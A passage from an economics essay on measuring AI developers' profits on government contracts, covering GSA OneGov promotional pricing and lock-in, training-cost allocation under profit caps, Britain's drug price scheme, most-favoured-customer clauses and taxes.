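A company that loses money for years and then makes a large profit will look greedy to anyone who sees only its final accounts. Suppose investors put 100 into a venture that returns a surplus of 10 after one year, 50 after two and 80 after three, and then ends. In the third year alone, the investors receive 80% of their original investment.

The return over the whole life of the venture is the rate *r* at which the surpluses are worth exactly what the investors paid:

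100 = 10 / (1 + *r*) + 50 / (1 + *r*)² + 80 / (1 + *r*)³

The return is about 14.6% a year, which is decent but not outrageous. The figure assumes that the investors knew the venture would succeed.

If half of such ventures fail completely, the expected surpluses are only 5, 25 and 40.

| | Outlay | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The venture succeeds | 100 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 14.6% |
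| Average, if half fail | 100 | 5 | 25 | 40 | −13.2% |

Investors who backed many of these ventures would get back 70 for every 100 they put in. If they required 10% a year, a success would have to pay about 199 in the third year instead of 80. With the original surpluses, they would need at least a 90% chance of success to earn that 10%, and a higher chance to earn any excess return.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 19% adjusted margin in the second quarter could be part of a good, bad or ordinary return, because it follows years of losses and comes before hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments. Investors evidently expect a very good return, since Tully reports an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Most of that value depends on profits the company hasn't yet earned, and anyone who buys shares at that price needs those profits just to earn an ordinary return.

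### One contract inside a large company

Company-wide figures also don't show how profitable individual contracts are. Suppose a government contract brought Anthropic $25 million in the third quarter and cost $5 million to serve, making the price five times the running cost. Without the contract, the company's adjusted margin would have been 14.9% instead of 15%. Outsiders could not spot the markup in the accounts, and the company would still have reported an operating loss for the quarter.

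Public sales are small by other measures too. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to each of its four frontier AI agreements, about what OpenAI spent on research every hour in 2025.

Share prices won't help much in measuring AI suppliers' excess returns on public contracts. Rogerson used them to estimate how much defence companies gained from winning an aircraft contract, but those contracts were large compared with the companies. If a $2 trillion developer won a contract worth $100 million in profit, its value should rise by 0.005%, which is 1/200 of an ordinary 1% move in its share price.

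### From one dollar to half price

The prices agencies pay are easier to track. OpenAI's $1 offer was part of OneGov, a software-buying programme that GSA began in 2025. Several other AI companies offered their products for a token sum. The offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

| Seller | Introductory price | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
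| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

The current terms come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November, and the older ones mainly from GSA's *OneGov IT*. *OneGov IT* lists Anthropic's old price as $1 per user, although MeriTalk reported in 2025 that Anthropic's terms matched OpenAI's. The difference could matter to a department with 80,000 employees, but either price was far below any plausible cost of providing the service.

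OpenAI settled first, with an agreement that runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and has no minimum order. Will reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026) that the agreement is also open to state, local and tribal governments, and so to about 23 million people.

Anthropic first extended its $1 offer to the end of October, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). Four days before the extension ended, GSA announced the 40% discount, which also had no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

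Google has extended its promotional price twice. The second extension appeared on GSA's website two days after the first had expired, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). Writing for the reseller Carahsoft, Khalsa explains in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (2026) that agencies ordering by 30 September would pay $0.47 for their first 12 months. An agency that ordered on the last day could therefore keep that price until September 2027.

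Suppliers earned no excess return from the promotional prices themselves. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. At the per-agency prices, 120 orders would have brought the sellers at most $120 in total.

GSA estimates that its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion by September 2026, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. That measure of savings is doubtful because many agencies would probably have bought far fewer subscriptions at the normal price, and some might have bought none. But it roughly indicates how much revenue the sellers could hope for if every user became an ordinary customer.

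### Tillipman's analysis of the opening offers

In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, compares the promotional prices to loss leaders, the products a shop sells below cost to bring in customers. A price of $1 or less makes it easy for an agency to adopt a model without working out what years of use will cost.

Federal purchasing rules define "buying-in" as offering a price below the expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss later, through contract changes or overpriced follow-on orders. Officials must try to prevent that recovery, for example by agreeing on prices for later years at the start. Tillipman argues that the OneGov offers create the same danger. Reseller price data show that the gap between the promotional price and the later price can be large.

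An agency can become locked in to an AI supplier even without technical barriers to switching. Employees learn how one chatbot behaves, save projects in it and build it into their daily work, while the office gradually loses people who remember how to do the work without it. An agency could export all its files and still find switching very disruptive. At a webinar reported by FedScoop, Tillipman described being attached to a Claude account in this way.

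An agency has the most bargaining power before its staff start using the product. It can ask for a limit on future prices or help with moving to a competitor, and turn down the offer if the seller refuses. A year later it needs the seller more, and Tillipman warns that agencies' present bargaining power "will not survive renewal".

Most of the renewal terms were not public. In August 2026, a month before the offers were due to expire, Carahsoft's page for Gemini said that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. The page for ChatGPT said that subscriptions would not renew automatically and that prices would depend on the number of users. The page for Claude gave the deadline but no price after that date.

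Tillipman proposes safeguards at the level of the contract, the agency's operations and the OneGov programme as a whole:

- **A binding later price.** The seller commits to what it will charge after the promotion before the agency begins using the product.
- **Limits on pilots.** The agency restricts a trial so that it stays a trial, which could mean a fixed end date and a limited number of users.
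- **Dependency tracking.** Officials record which work relies on the product, so that they know how hard it would be to leave.
- **Public terms.** Every company that joins OneGov discloses its renewal and other long-term conditions in the same form.

These safeguards address the price and the agency's ability to leave. None of them requires the government to calculate the seller's profit, so they would be much easier to use than a profit cap.

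The warning has some precedent. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the AI offers with Microsoft's offer of a "free" security upgrade to the government after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Insiders later told ProPublica, where Dudley works, that Microsoft had designed the offer to increase its profits and keep competitors out.

### When a cheap first year becomes expensive

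A promotional loss makes it harder to say when a later price is excessive. Suppose a service costs $30 million a year to provide, and an ordinary price would be $35 million. The developer charges $1 in the first year and $50 million in each of the next two. It loses $30 million, then makes a $20 million surplus in each later year, for a return of about 21.5% a year. That return might be fair if there was a real chance the agency would leave after the first year.

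The agency paid $30 million above the ordinary price over the second and third years but saved $35 million in the first, so after three years it is $5 million ahead. A fourth year at $50 million would put it $10 million behind, and each further year at that price would add $15 million to the loss. The agency therefore comes out ahead only if it can leave by the end of the third year.

An official following the buying-in rules would try to stop the seller from recovering any of its $30 million, while an investor would count the loss as part of the investment. The official has the better argument if the company would have supplied the service at an ordinary price from the beginning, because the loss was then unnecessary. Counting such a loss would let a seller justify almost any later price by pointing to its earlier discount.

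### What happened at renewal

OpenAI's new agreement is better for agencies than Tillipman's analysis might have led them to expect. The reseller's page had pointed to per-user pricing, but OpenAI waived its user fee and halved the token price. Agencies can also stop using the service without paying for a minimum order. Competition may have helped, since Google, xAI and Perplexity were still selling their products for less than a dollar.

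The agreement also confirms part of the warning. OpenAI announced the agreement 20 days before the old offer expired, long after agencies had adopted ChatGPT. The published terms fix the discount but not the price it applies to. If OpenAI doubled its standard token price, an agency would pay what the public pays today.

A fixed price would have its own problem, because token prices may fall. Suppose the standard price is $10 per million tokens, so agencies start by paying $5. The table shows what they would pay under different terms if the standard price changed.

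| Standard price a year later | Fixed at $5 | Half the standard price | Whichever is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $5 | $2 | $2 |
| $10 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $16 | $5 | $8 | $5 |

The last column shows the best version of Tillipman's binding later price. A fixed price alone could leave an agency paying more than the public pays.

Sellers may be earning excess returns even when prices are falling, because costs can fall faster. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the cost of running AI at a given level of capability has dropped about tenfold a year. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 to provide and an agency pays $5. A year later, they cost 50 cents to provide and the agency pays $2, half the standard price of $4. The agency's price has fallen by 60%, while the seller's margin has risen from zero to 75%.

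A tenfold fall in a year is about 44% a quarter. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or roughly 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. The comparison is loose because customers often move to newer models that do more and cost more to run, but it gives little reason to assume that customers receive the whole saving.

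A lower token price also doesn't guarantee a lower bill. According to the McKinsey report, AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a basic chatbot query. In the example above, a task that used a million tokens would have cost $5. An agent that used 5 million to 30 million tokens at the new price of $2 per million would cost $10 to $60. The agent might do much better work, but the agency couldn't tell from the discount whether the extra tokens were worth buying. Wilkinson reports that the analyst firm Gartner has complained that sellers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, so a seller could raise the price of a task without changing the price of a token.

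The clearest sign of lock-in comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, which announced in October 2026 that it planned to buy Claude services from Anthropic without competition while it prepared a larger contest among AI suppliers. The department said that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, as Alder reports in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). Several other models can do all of these things. The department needed Anthropic in particular for "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

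Tillipman called the notice an apparent admission of dependence and questioned whether the inconvenience of switching could justify a sole-source award. That criticism seems right, but the department can evidently switch suppliers when it has to. Earlier in the year, its Food and Drug Administration began moving a chatbot called Elsa from Claude to Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government.

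The notice also doesn't show that Anthropic overcharged. A week later, every federal agency could buy Claude tokens at a 40% discount with no minimum order, which presumably limits what the department would agree to pay. A dependent customer is easier to exploit, but nobody has published evidence that Anthropic or any other frontier developer has raised an agency's price above what a new customer would pay.

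### Which data would reveal an excess return

FedScoop reports that Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, predicted in December 2025 that AI companies would renew on "fact-based pricing". He expected companies to show agencies how much the agencies had used, what it cost to provide and how much the company wanted to earn. The terms GSA has published so far give a percentage discount from the seller's own price but don't include the seller's costs.

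To measure an excess return on a public contract, an auditor would need several kinds of information that are currently in different hands.

| Data | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from when the developer committed its money, including the chance of failure | Developer and investors | The return that investors needed |
| The cost of serving the agency each year, including the promotional year | Developer | The surplus or loss over the contract's life |
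| Everything the agency paid, including through resellers and cloud companies | Agency and intermediaries | The real price |
| What new customers of similar size pay after discounts | Developer | Whether lock-in raised the price |
| Results of developers that failed | Their investors | Whether the winners' profits exceed the losers' losses |

The forecasts must date from the time of the investment. The best evidence would be the documents the developer gave investors then, although companies raising money tend to exaggerate their chances of success.

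The comparison with new customers is the most practical place to start because it doesn't require estimating risk or dividing up the cost of training. The case against TransDigm was most persuasive where its prices jumped after a takeover but the part stayed the same. For AI, the equivalent would be an agency paying more than a new customer for the same work. The agency should compare the full cost of a task, since the token discount is the same for everyone and a seller could recover it through extra services or heavier token use.

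The health department's planned competition could provide such a comparison. If rival developers offer the same service for much less than the department pays under its interim award, the difference will suggest how much extra it pays because it depends on Claude, unless the rivals are offering another cheap first year.

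## Whether profit can be measured on a model sold to every sector

An agency can check whether it pays more than a new customer without knowing the supplier's costs. To apply a profit cap, someone must decide how much of those costs belongs to the contract. Each request to a frontier model uses a measurable amount of computing, so the cost of running the model is fairly easy to assign. The cost of training is much harder to assign because it is a joint cost, shared across all the model's customers.

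### One contract with three profits

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion training a model and earns $20 billion in a year selling it to banks, hospitals, ministries and other customers. One government pays $200 million, or 1% of that revenue. Its staff account for 2% of usage, and the computing to serve them costs $80 million. The table shows three ways to divide the cost of training, and the most the government would pay under each if the contract capped profit at 10% of cost.

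| Method | Training charged to the government | Total cost | Profit | Profit as a share of cost | Price under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By usage | $100 million | $180 million | $20 million | 11% | $198 million |
| By revenue | $50 million | $130 million | $70 million | 54% | $143 million |
| No training charged | $0 | $80 million | $120 million | 150% | $88 million |

The developer would prefer to allocate training costs by usage, and could argue that a customer who makes 2% of the requests should pay 2% of the cost. Allocating by revenue can also be justified, since customers who pay less per request contribute less toward training. The government might prefer to pay for no training at all, because the developer would have trained the model for its private customers anyway. No accounting rule establishes which figure is correct. The choice changes the capped price by $110 million,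 more than half the value of the contract.

Economic theory narrows the range very little, because any price between $80 million and $5.08 billion is free of cross-subsidy in the usual sense. If the government paid less, other customers would be subsidising it. If it paid more, it could have trained and run the same model itself for less.

Sharing training costs by revenue is circular, because the cap changes the revenue. At the capped price of $143 million, the government provides only about 0.7% of the developer's revenue, so its share of training costs falls, which lowers the cap again. The price settles at about $122 million. Charging the government nothing for training works only while other customers pay for it. If running costs are proportional to usage, serving everyone costs $4 billion. If every customer insisted on this method with a 10% cap, the developer would collect $4.4 billion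 against total costs of $9 billion.

### Which training, and over how long

The example assumes that the developer sells the model for one year. Developers often replace their leading models within months, but may keep selling the old ones at lower prices. If the developer expects to sell the model for two years and spreads the cost evenly over both, the government's usage-based charge falls to $50 million a year and the profit rises from 11% to 54% of cost. The parties would have to agree on how long the model would be sold before anyone knew when a better model would appear.

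They would also have to decide what counts as training. Suppose the developer spent another $3 billion on experiments and failed models. Allocating 2% of that to the government contract adds $60 million to the contract's costs and turns the $20 million profit into a $40 million loss. Leaving out the failures would overstate the developer's return, for the reasons given in the first section. But some of the $3 billion may have gone toward the next model, whose customers will pay for it too.

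Usage itself can be measured in several ways, including by tokens and by computing. Developers sell large and small versions of their models, and a small version uses much less computing per token. If the government's staff mostly used a small version, they might account for 2% of the tokens but 0.5% of the computing. Allocating training costs by computing would assign $25 million to the government contract, and the profit would be 90% of cost.

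Britain's defence rules allow costs that are "attributable to the contract", but they don't settle how much of a shared training cost that includes. An auditor can check that the developer spent $5 billion on training, but the parties have to negotiate how much of it to charge to the contract. To do this sensibly, they have to agree on a method before the work starts, and the developer has to use the same method for all its customers. Otherwise it could charge this government 2% of the training cost based on usage and its other customers 99% based on revenue, and recover 101% of what it spent.

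### Britain's cap on drug companies

Medicines raise the same problem. A company develops a drug once and sells it around the world, and the tablets may cost very little to make. Britain nevertheless limited drug companies' profits on sales to the National Health Service (NHS) for decades, through voluntary agreements with the industry that began in 1957 and became known as the Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme (PPRS). An inquiry chaired by Lord Sainsbury in the 1960s established the principle of limiting the return on the capital used to supply the NHS, according to *Understanding the 2009 PPRS*, a guide by the drug industry's association, the ABPI.

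The scheme covered each company's branded NHS medicines as a group, so officials never had to calculate the profit on a single drug. Department of Health's *The Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme 2009* sets out how the later version worked:

1. A company chose its own price for a medicine with a new active ingredient, but needed permission to raise it later.
2. Each year, a company with large NHS sales reported its revenue, costs and capital, and divided shared costs between NHS medicines and its other business.
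3. Officials removed costs they considered unreasonable and applied limits to research and marketing.
4. They compared the remaining profit with a target of 21% of capital. Companies with little capital in Britain had a target of 6% of sales instead.
5. A company could keep up to 140% of its target, or 29.4% of capital. Above that, it had to repay the excess, cut its prices or accept limits on price rises.

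This margin of tolerance applied to profits below the target as well as above it. A company could apply for a price increase only if it expected to earn less than 40% of its target profit, and the increase could raise its profit to no more than 65% of the target.

Under the scheme's research allowance, a company could count research costs of up to 20% of its NHS sales, plus up to 10% more for patented medicines and medicines for children. It had to show that it had spent the money, but not necessarily on drugs for British patients. The Department of Health described the allowance as partly a contribution to the worldwide cost of research. The two sides set the maximum by negotiation rather than measurement, raising it from 23% of sales in the 1999 scheme to 28% in 2005 and 30% in 2009.

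The same approach would produce a fourth profit figure for the AI contract above. An allowance of 30% of sales adds $60 million for training, which brings the cost to $140 million and leaves a profit of $60 million. A developer that rents its computing has little capital, so the sales target would probably apply. The developer could then keep 8.4% of sales, or $16.8 million, and would repay $43.2 million. An allowance is simple and predictable, but 30% might be much too low for AI, since OpenAI spent about 147% of its revenue on research in 2025.

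### Reported losses and assessed profits

Drug companies and officials calculated very different profits from the same sales. In 2003, the companies assessed on capital reported a combined loss of £477 million, a return of −14.0%. After reviewing their accounts, officials calculated a profit of £506 million, a return of 19.7%, according to the Department of Health's *Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme Ninth Report to Parliament* (2006). The officials allowed £205 million of the £546 million that companies claimed for sales promotion, cut research costs by £118 million and other costs by £524 million, and reduced the companies' assessed capital by a quarter.

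*The Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme Twelfth Report to Parliament* (Department of Health, 2014) gives an even wider gap for 2009, when companies reported a loss of £151 million but officials assessed a profit of £1,489 million. The main reason was transfer pricing, the prices that one part of a company charges another. If a British subsidiary bought £100 million of medicines from its foreign parent, its accounts showed £100 million of costs. When the company gave no breakdown, officials treated £59 million of that as manufacturing, £21 million as research and £20 million as profit.

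Officials also added the permitted profit in transfer prices to the company's target, so the limit rose along with the assessed profit. The gap therefore doesn't mean that companies were hiding £1.6 billion of excess profit. But a foreign AI developer selling through a British subsidiary would raise the same problem. The subsidiary would pay its parent for access to the model, and by setting that price the parent could make the British business look as profitable or unprofitable as it wished.

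The process was slow, though it needed few officials. In 2006, the equivalent of 8.5 full-time staff ran the scheme, and they took an average of 223 days to settle the 2003 returns. The Department of Health complained that some companies were slow to explain how they had divided their costs. *The Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme Eleventh Report to Parliament* (Lee, 2012) records that, by 2009, 23% of returns were still missing a year after the company's financial year ended. With similar delays, a frontier model could be obsolete before officials settled the profit on it.

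### Why companies repaid so little

From October 1986 to December 1991, 38 companies made 102 repayments totalling £61.4 million (Hansard (1991)). For the 1992 returns, companies repaid £25.9 million, a figure that includes excess spending on promotion (Hansard (1997)). Almost all companies over the limit preferred to make a repayment rather than cut prices. Repayments later fell to 0.01% of industry sales between 1999 and 2004, according to Chemistry World's *Pharmaceutical price regulation scheme will be replaced by more stringent controls*. On the £5.3 billion of sales covered by the 2003 returns, that would be about £530,000 a year.

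The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, reviewed the scheme in 2007. Keyworth and Yarrow's *Review of the Office of Fair Trading's Market Study* (2007) summarises the findings. The office considered profit regulation "ill-suited to an innovative industry" and found that the cap no longer restrained most companies. Its greatest concern was that neither the profit cap nor the scheme's general price cuts made a drug's price reflect how much the drug helped patients. A company could stay within its limit while charging a high price for a drug that was no better than a cheap alternative. The law firm CMS's *OFT's PPRS market study* explains that the office recommended that the government set a value-based price for each drug instead of capping the profit on a company's whole range.

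The office also identified more than £500 million of NHS spending in 2005 that could have gone to more cost-effective uses. Keyworth and Yarrow object that it looked only at drugs whose prices would fall under the new system, not at those whose prices might rise. The industry's association paid for about half of their review, but the objection is sound, so the £500 million is not an estimate of the net saving. Keyworth and Yarrow agree with the office that the profit cap had become less of a constraint, so the two sides disagree mainly about what should replace it.

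The small repayments could mean that drug companies earned no excess returns, or that the limit was too high to capture any. *Funding innovation for treatment for rare diseases* compares the ceiling of 29.4% of capital with an estimated cost of capital of around 11% for drug companies. Book capital leaves out much of what a drug company has spent on research, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Repayments also don't show whether companies kept prices down to avoid exceeding their limits.

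The government also had mixed motives, since one of the scheme's stated aims was to promote a strong and profitable drug industry. A journal commentary, *Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme*, argues that ministers had always cared less about the cost to the NHS than about the industry's apparent benefits to the economy. A government that hopes to attract AI developers could be equally reluctant to set a tight limit.

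Britain kept the 21% target in the 2009 scheme, but companies could avoid the profit test by staying out of the scheme, which was voluntary. They then came under statutory price controls, which didn't require them to report their profits. Lee notes that six companies that would otherwise have had to file returns had stayed out.

In 2014 the government introduced a scheme in which companies paid when NHS spending on branded medicines grew faster than an agreed rate, whatever their profits. They paid £74 million for the first three months alone, according to Pharmafile, more than companies had repaid in the five years from 1986, without adjusting for inflation. The statutory scheme now also uses a headline payment percentage, according to a 2026 UK government impact assessment. With such payments, officials don't have to divide research costs, but companies must pay even if they make no profit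 on their British sales. Smaller companies complained that the 2014 payments could put them in serious financial trouble.

### Matching the best private price

A government could avoid measuring profit by tying its price to what private customers pay. A most-favoured-customer clause entitles a buyer to a price as low as any comparable customer gets. OpenAI's agreement with federal agencies instead takes 50% off the list price, which large private customers may not be paying. If the list price is $10 and a bank has negotiated $4, an agency pays $5 under OpenAI's agreement and $4 under a most-favoured-customer clause.

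For decades, GSA used a version of this in its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from. Venable's *GSA Schedule Contractors Take Note* (2025) explains the price reductions clause. A company tells GSA which customers get its best prices, and the two sides choose a customer or group of customers as a benchmark. If the company later gives that customer or group a better deal, it has to pass on the improvement to every agency buying through the schedule.

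GSA's *Price Reductions* clause (2026) requires the developer to maintain the relationship between the government's price and the benchmark customer's price throughout the contract. Suppose the benchmark customers are banks, which pay $8 for a million tokens, and agencies pay 5% less, or $7.60. If the developer cuts the banks' price to $6, it has to cut the agencies' price to $5.70.

Under the clause, one salesperson's discount to one benchmark customer could reduce the company's revenue from government orders by millions of dollars, and a company that overlooks such a discount may face accusations of fraud. GSA itself called the pricing rules its most burdensome paperwork and said they kept small businesses out of the market. Its inspector general disagreed, arguing that the law required schedule contracts to produce the lowest overall cost and so effectively required the clause. The final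 text of the fiscal 2026 defence bill weakens that argument by replacing "lowest overall cost alternative" with "best value" for military purchases.

GSA has largely abandoned most-favoured pricing. In 2016 it began testing a replacement, under which companies report what government customers pay and officials compare those prices with other sellers' (Federal Register (2016)). Holland & Knight (2026) reported in February that companies would no longer have to disclose their most favoured customers. The consultancy Federal Schedules' *What is TDR?* says that an update on 2 April 2026 made the new system mandatory for all schedule contractors. In June, GSA's rulebook still included the old clause for contracts with the older reporting terms (*MAS price reductions* (2026)).

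The new reports may not help much with AI. The inspector general said in June 2025 that 73% of that year's reported sales data were unusable, according to Venable. Even good data would show only what other agencies pay, and they may all be paying the same high price.

Most-favoured pricing would also be hard to apply to AI because customers buy on different terms. Suppose a bank pays $4 because it has committed to buying $500 million of computing over three years, and an agency wants the same price with no minimum order. The developer could reasonably say that the two customers aren't comparable. It could also give the bank free engineering help instead of a lower token price, leaving no discount for the agency to claim.

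### Medicaid and other patients' drug prices

Tying the public price to private prices can also change the private ones. The best-known evidence comes from Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, which covered prescription drugs for more than 50 million people in 2003. Medicaid based what it paid for each drug on the drug's average price in the private sector, so a company collected less from Medicaid if it gave private customers a discount and more if it raised their prices.

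In *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement*, Duggan and Scott Morton (2006) tested whether companies responded to this incentive. They calculated Medicaid's share of the market for each of the top 200 drugs in 1997 and in 2002. If the rule pushed prices up, drugs that relied heavily on Medicaid should have been more expensive for everyone else. They found that, among otherwise similar drugs, a Medicaid share 10 percentage points higher (30% rather than 20%, for example) went with an average prescription price 7% to 10% higher.

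Drugs that many Medicaid patients take may be expensive for other reasons. In an earlier version of the study, Duggan and Scott Morton (2004) report that the result held after they accounted for the type of drug, generic competition, the number of competing brands and the years since the drug's launch. That rules out the most obvious explanations, but the drugs could still differ in other ways that affect their prices.

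They also found that companies with newer drugs and large Medicaid sales were more likely to introduce new versions of them. A new version let the company set a higher starting price. An AI developer could similarly escape a clause that covered one named model by releasing a new version.

The study concerns a link to the average private price. Since 1990, Medicaid has also been entitled to the best price any private buyer gets, which is closer to a most-favoured-customer clause. This rule creates a similar incentive, but it mostly discourages large discounts to individual buyers.

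### When the same thing would happen to tokens

A numerical example shows when AI prices would rise. Suppose a developer with no close rivals spends $2 to process a million tokens. At a price of $6, private customers buy 400 trillion tokens a year, and they buy 100 trillion fewer for each dollar the price goes up. The developer makes the most profit from them at exactly $6. A government then agrees to buy *G* trillion tokens at the private price, whatever that turns out to be. At a price of *P* dollars, the developer's profit in millions of dollars is

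(*P* − 2) × (1,000 − 100*P* + *G*)

and the most profitable price becomes 6 + *G*/200.

| Government's tokens | Share of all tokens at $6 | New price | Private customers' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $6.00 | 400 trillion |
| 4 trillion | 1% | $6.02 | 398 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 20% | $6.50 | 350 trillion |
| 400 trillion | 50% | $8.00 | 200 trillion |

The effect is large only when the government is a large customer, so a single clause would probably raise the private price of a frontier model by very little. But even a small rise can add up to a large sum relative to the contract. In the 1% case, private customers would pay about $8 million more in total, a third of the government's $24 million bill. If many governments demanded such clauses, the effect would grow with their combined share.

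Two of the example's assumptions make the rise larger than it would probably be today. A developer that raised its price would lose customers to rivals, and agencies with fixed budgets would use fewer tokens as the price rose. Medicaid patients, by contrast, pay little or nothing for their drugs, so a higher price hardly affects how much they use.

A clause that ties the government's price to what private customers actually pay gives the developer a reason to refuse them discounts. If the clause uses the list price instead, as OpenAI's agreement does, the developer could raise that price and secretly give bigger discounts to large private customers, such as banks. Those customers would then pay the same as before, and the government would pay more.

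A low price in one country can also lower prices in others. The Office of Fair Trading found that other countries used British drug prices as a guide when setting their own, so a company that accepted a low price in Britain could lose revenue elsewhere. If many governments had most-favoured-customer clauses for AI, a developer would be reluctant to offer schools in a poor country a low price, because those governments could ask for the same price.

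### Contract caps, public-sector caps and taxes

A government that still wants to limit profit directly could cap the developer's total profit across all its public contracts, as the medicines scheme did with NHS sales and the old Renegotiation Board did with American defence work. The developer could then offset losses on some contracts against gains on others, but couldn't avoid the cap by splitting its sales into small orders.

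A wider cap that pools public contracts still requires a decision about how much of the training cost to charge to them. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on training and earns $20 billion in revenue, and public customers account for 5% of that revenue and 8% of usage. They pay $1 billion for services that cost $320 million to run. Their share of the training cost is $400 million if divided by usage and $250 million if divided by revenue. The profit on public business is therefore 39% of cost by usage, 75% by revenue and 212% if no training cost is charged, and pooling the contracts does not narrow that range.

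A tax on the whole company's profit avoids the need to divide training costs between customers. If a developer has $20 billion in revenue and spends $4 billion running the model and $5 billion training it, its profit is $11 billion regardless of how those training costs are divided. Congress made a similar change in 1940, when it replaced its profit limits on ship and aircraft contracts with an excess-profits tax.

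| | Problem it removes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on one contract | A high price on that contract, if the parties agree on its cost | How much training to charge to the contract |
| Cap on all public business | Offsetting losses and small orders | How much training to charge to public customers |
| Tax on all profits | Dividing training between customers | The price the agency pays, and dividing profit between years and countries |

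A tax does little for an overcharged agency. If a developer charges the US government $50 million too much, the 21% federal corporation tax returns at most $10.5 million, and that money goes to the Treasury instead of the agency. A foreign government can normally tax only the profit that the developer reports in its country. Under the 2009 medicines scheme, a company that gave no breakdown of its transfer prices had to confirm that it would use the same prices in its corporation tax calculation. A tax would therefore have been based on the transfer prices that officials disregarded when they assessed the company's profits.

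An ordinary profit tax also doesn't separate excess returns from fair payment for risk, and it can discourage investment if failed projects get no tax relief. The $1 billion model from the first section has one chance in four of bringing in $5 billion, and its investors need an expected return of 25%. If it succeeds, a 25% tax on profit takes $1 billion and leaves $4 billion. The expected payoff is then $1 billion, which only covers the investment, so investors won't fund the model.

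The government could fix this by sharing the losses. If it refunds 25% of the investment at the start and takes 25% of whatever the model brings in, investors put up $750 million and receive $3.75 billion from a success. Their expected payoff is $937.5 million, still a 25% return, so the tax doesn't discourage the investment, and nobody has to estimate the chance of success. But the government has to pay $250 million toward every model, including the three in four that fail. An established company can get much of the same relief by deducting its failures from other profits. A start-up with no profits has to wait, and may close before it can use the deduction.

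## How buyers' expertise changes contract terms

To cap the profit on a frontier model, officials have to divide its training cost among the developer's contracts and products, and there is no natural way to do this. Some people argue that governments should work on becoming better customers instead, because an official who knows what a model can do, what it costs to run and what could replace it will get better terms than a profit rule would.

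The agency with a million case files pays $10 a file, or $7.70 if the supplier's profit is capped at 10% of its $7 cost. An official who understands the technology might test the supplier's smaller model and find that it handles 80% of the files just as well. The supplier charges $2 a file for the smaller model, which costs it $1 a file to run.

| | Agency pays | Supplier's cost | Supplier's profit |
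|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no cap | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Large model, 10% cap | $7.7 million | $7 million | $0.7 million |
| Mostly the small model, no cap | $3.6 million | $2.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Mostly the small model, 10% cap | $2.42 million | $2.2 million | $0.22 million |

The official's test saves $6.4 million, nearly three times as much as the cap alone. The test saves more than the cap if the small model can handle at least 29% of the files. The supplier has no reason to suggest the change, because it would earn less with or without a cap.

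A cap would save another $1.18 million after the test, so a government could use both. Whether it should rely mainly on its officials' skill depends partly on how much difference that skill makes in practice.

### Different prices for the same goods

Buyers' skill is easiest to study in purchases of standard products, because a public body that pays more than others for the same office paper has probably bought badly. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, compared the prices Italian public bodies paid for such products. Their data cover 6,068 purchases of 21 products by 208 bodies, according to *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023). *Purchasing Medical Devices* (Bucciol, Camboni and Valbonesi, 2020) reports their finding that spending would have fallen by 21% if every body had paid as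 little as those at the 10th percentile of prices.

Bandiera and her co-authors distinguished active waste, which benefits the official (through a bribe, for example), from passive waste, which doesn't. Passive waste made up 83% of the total, which suggests that catching corrupt officials would recover only a small part of the money. But training might not recover the rest, because passive waste includes red tape as well as ignorance. In the working-paper version, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2008) reported that central government paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies. An official in a ministry may know that a price is too high but lack the freedom to refuse it.

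Russian data are better for studying individual officials, because many of them work with several organisations. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used 16 million public purchases from 2011 to 2016. They grouped near-identical goods by analysing the text of the contracts, then looked at how prices changed when an organisation switched from one procurement officer to another. If a school starts paying less when a new officer takes over, and the officer's other employers also pay low prices, the officer is probably part of the reason.

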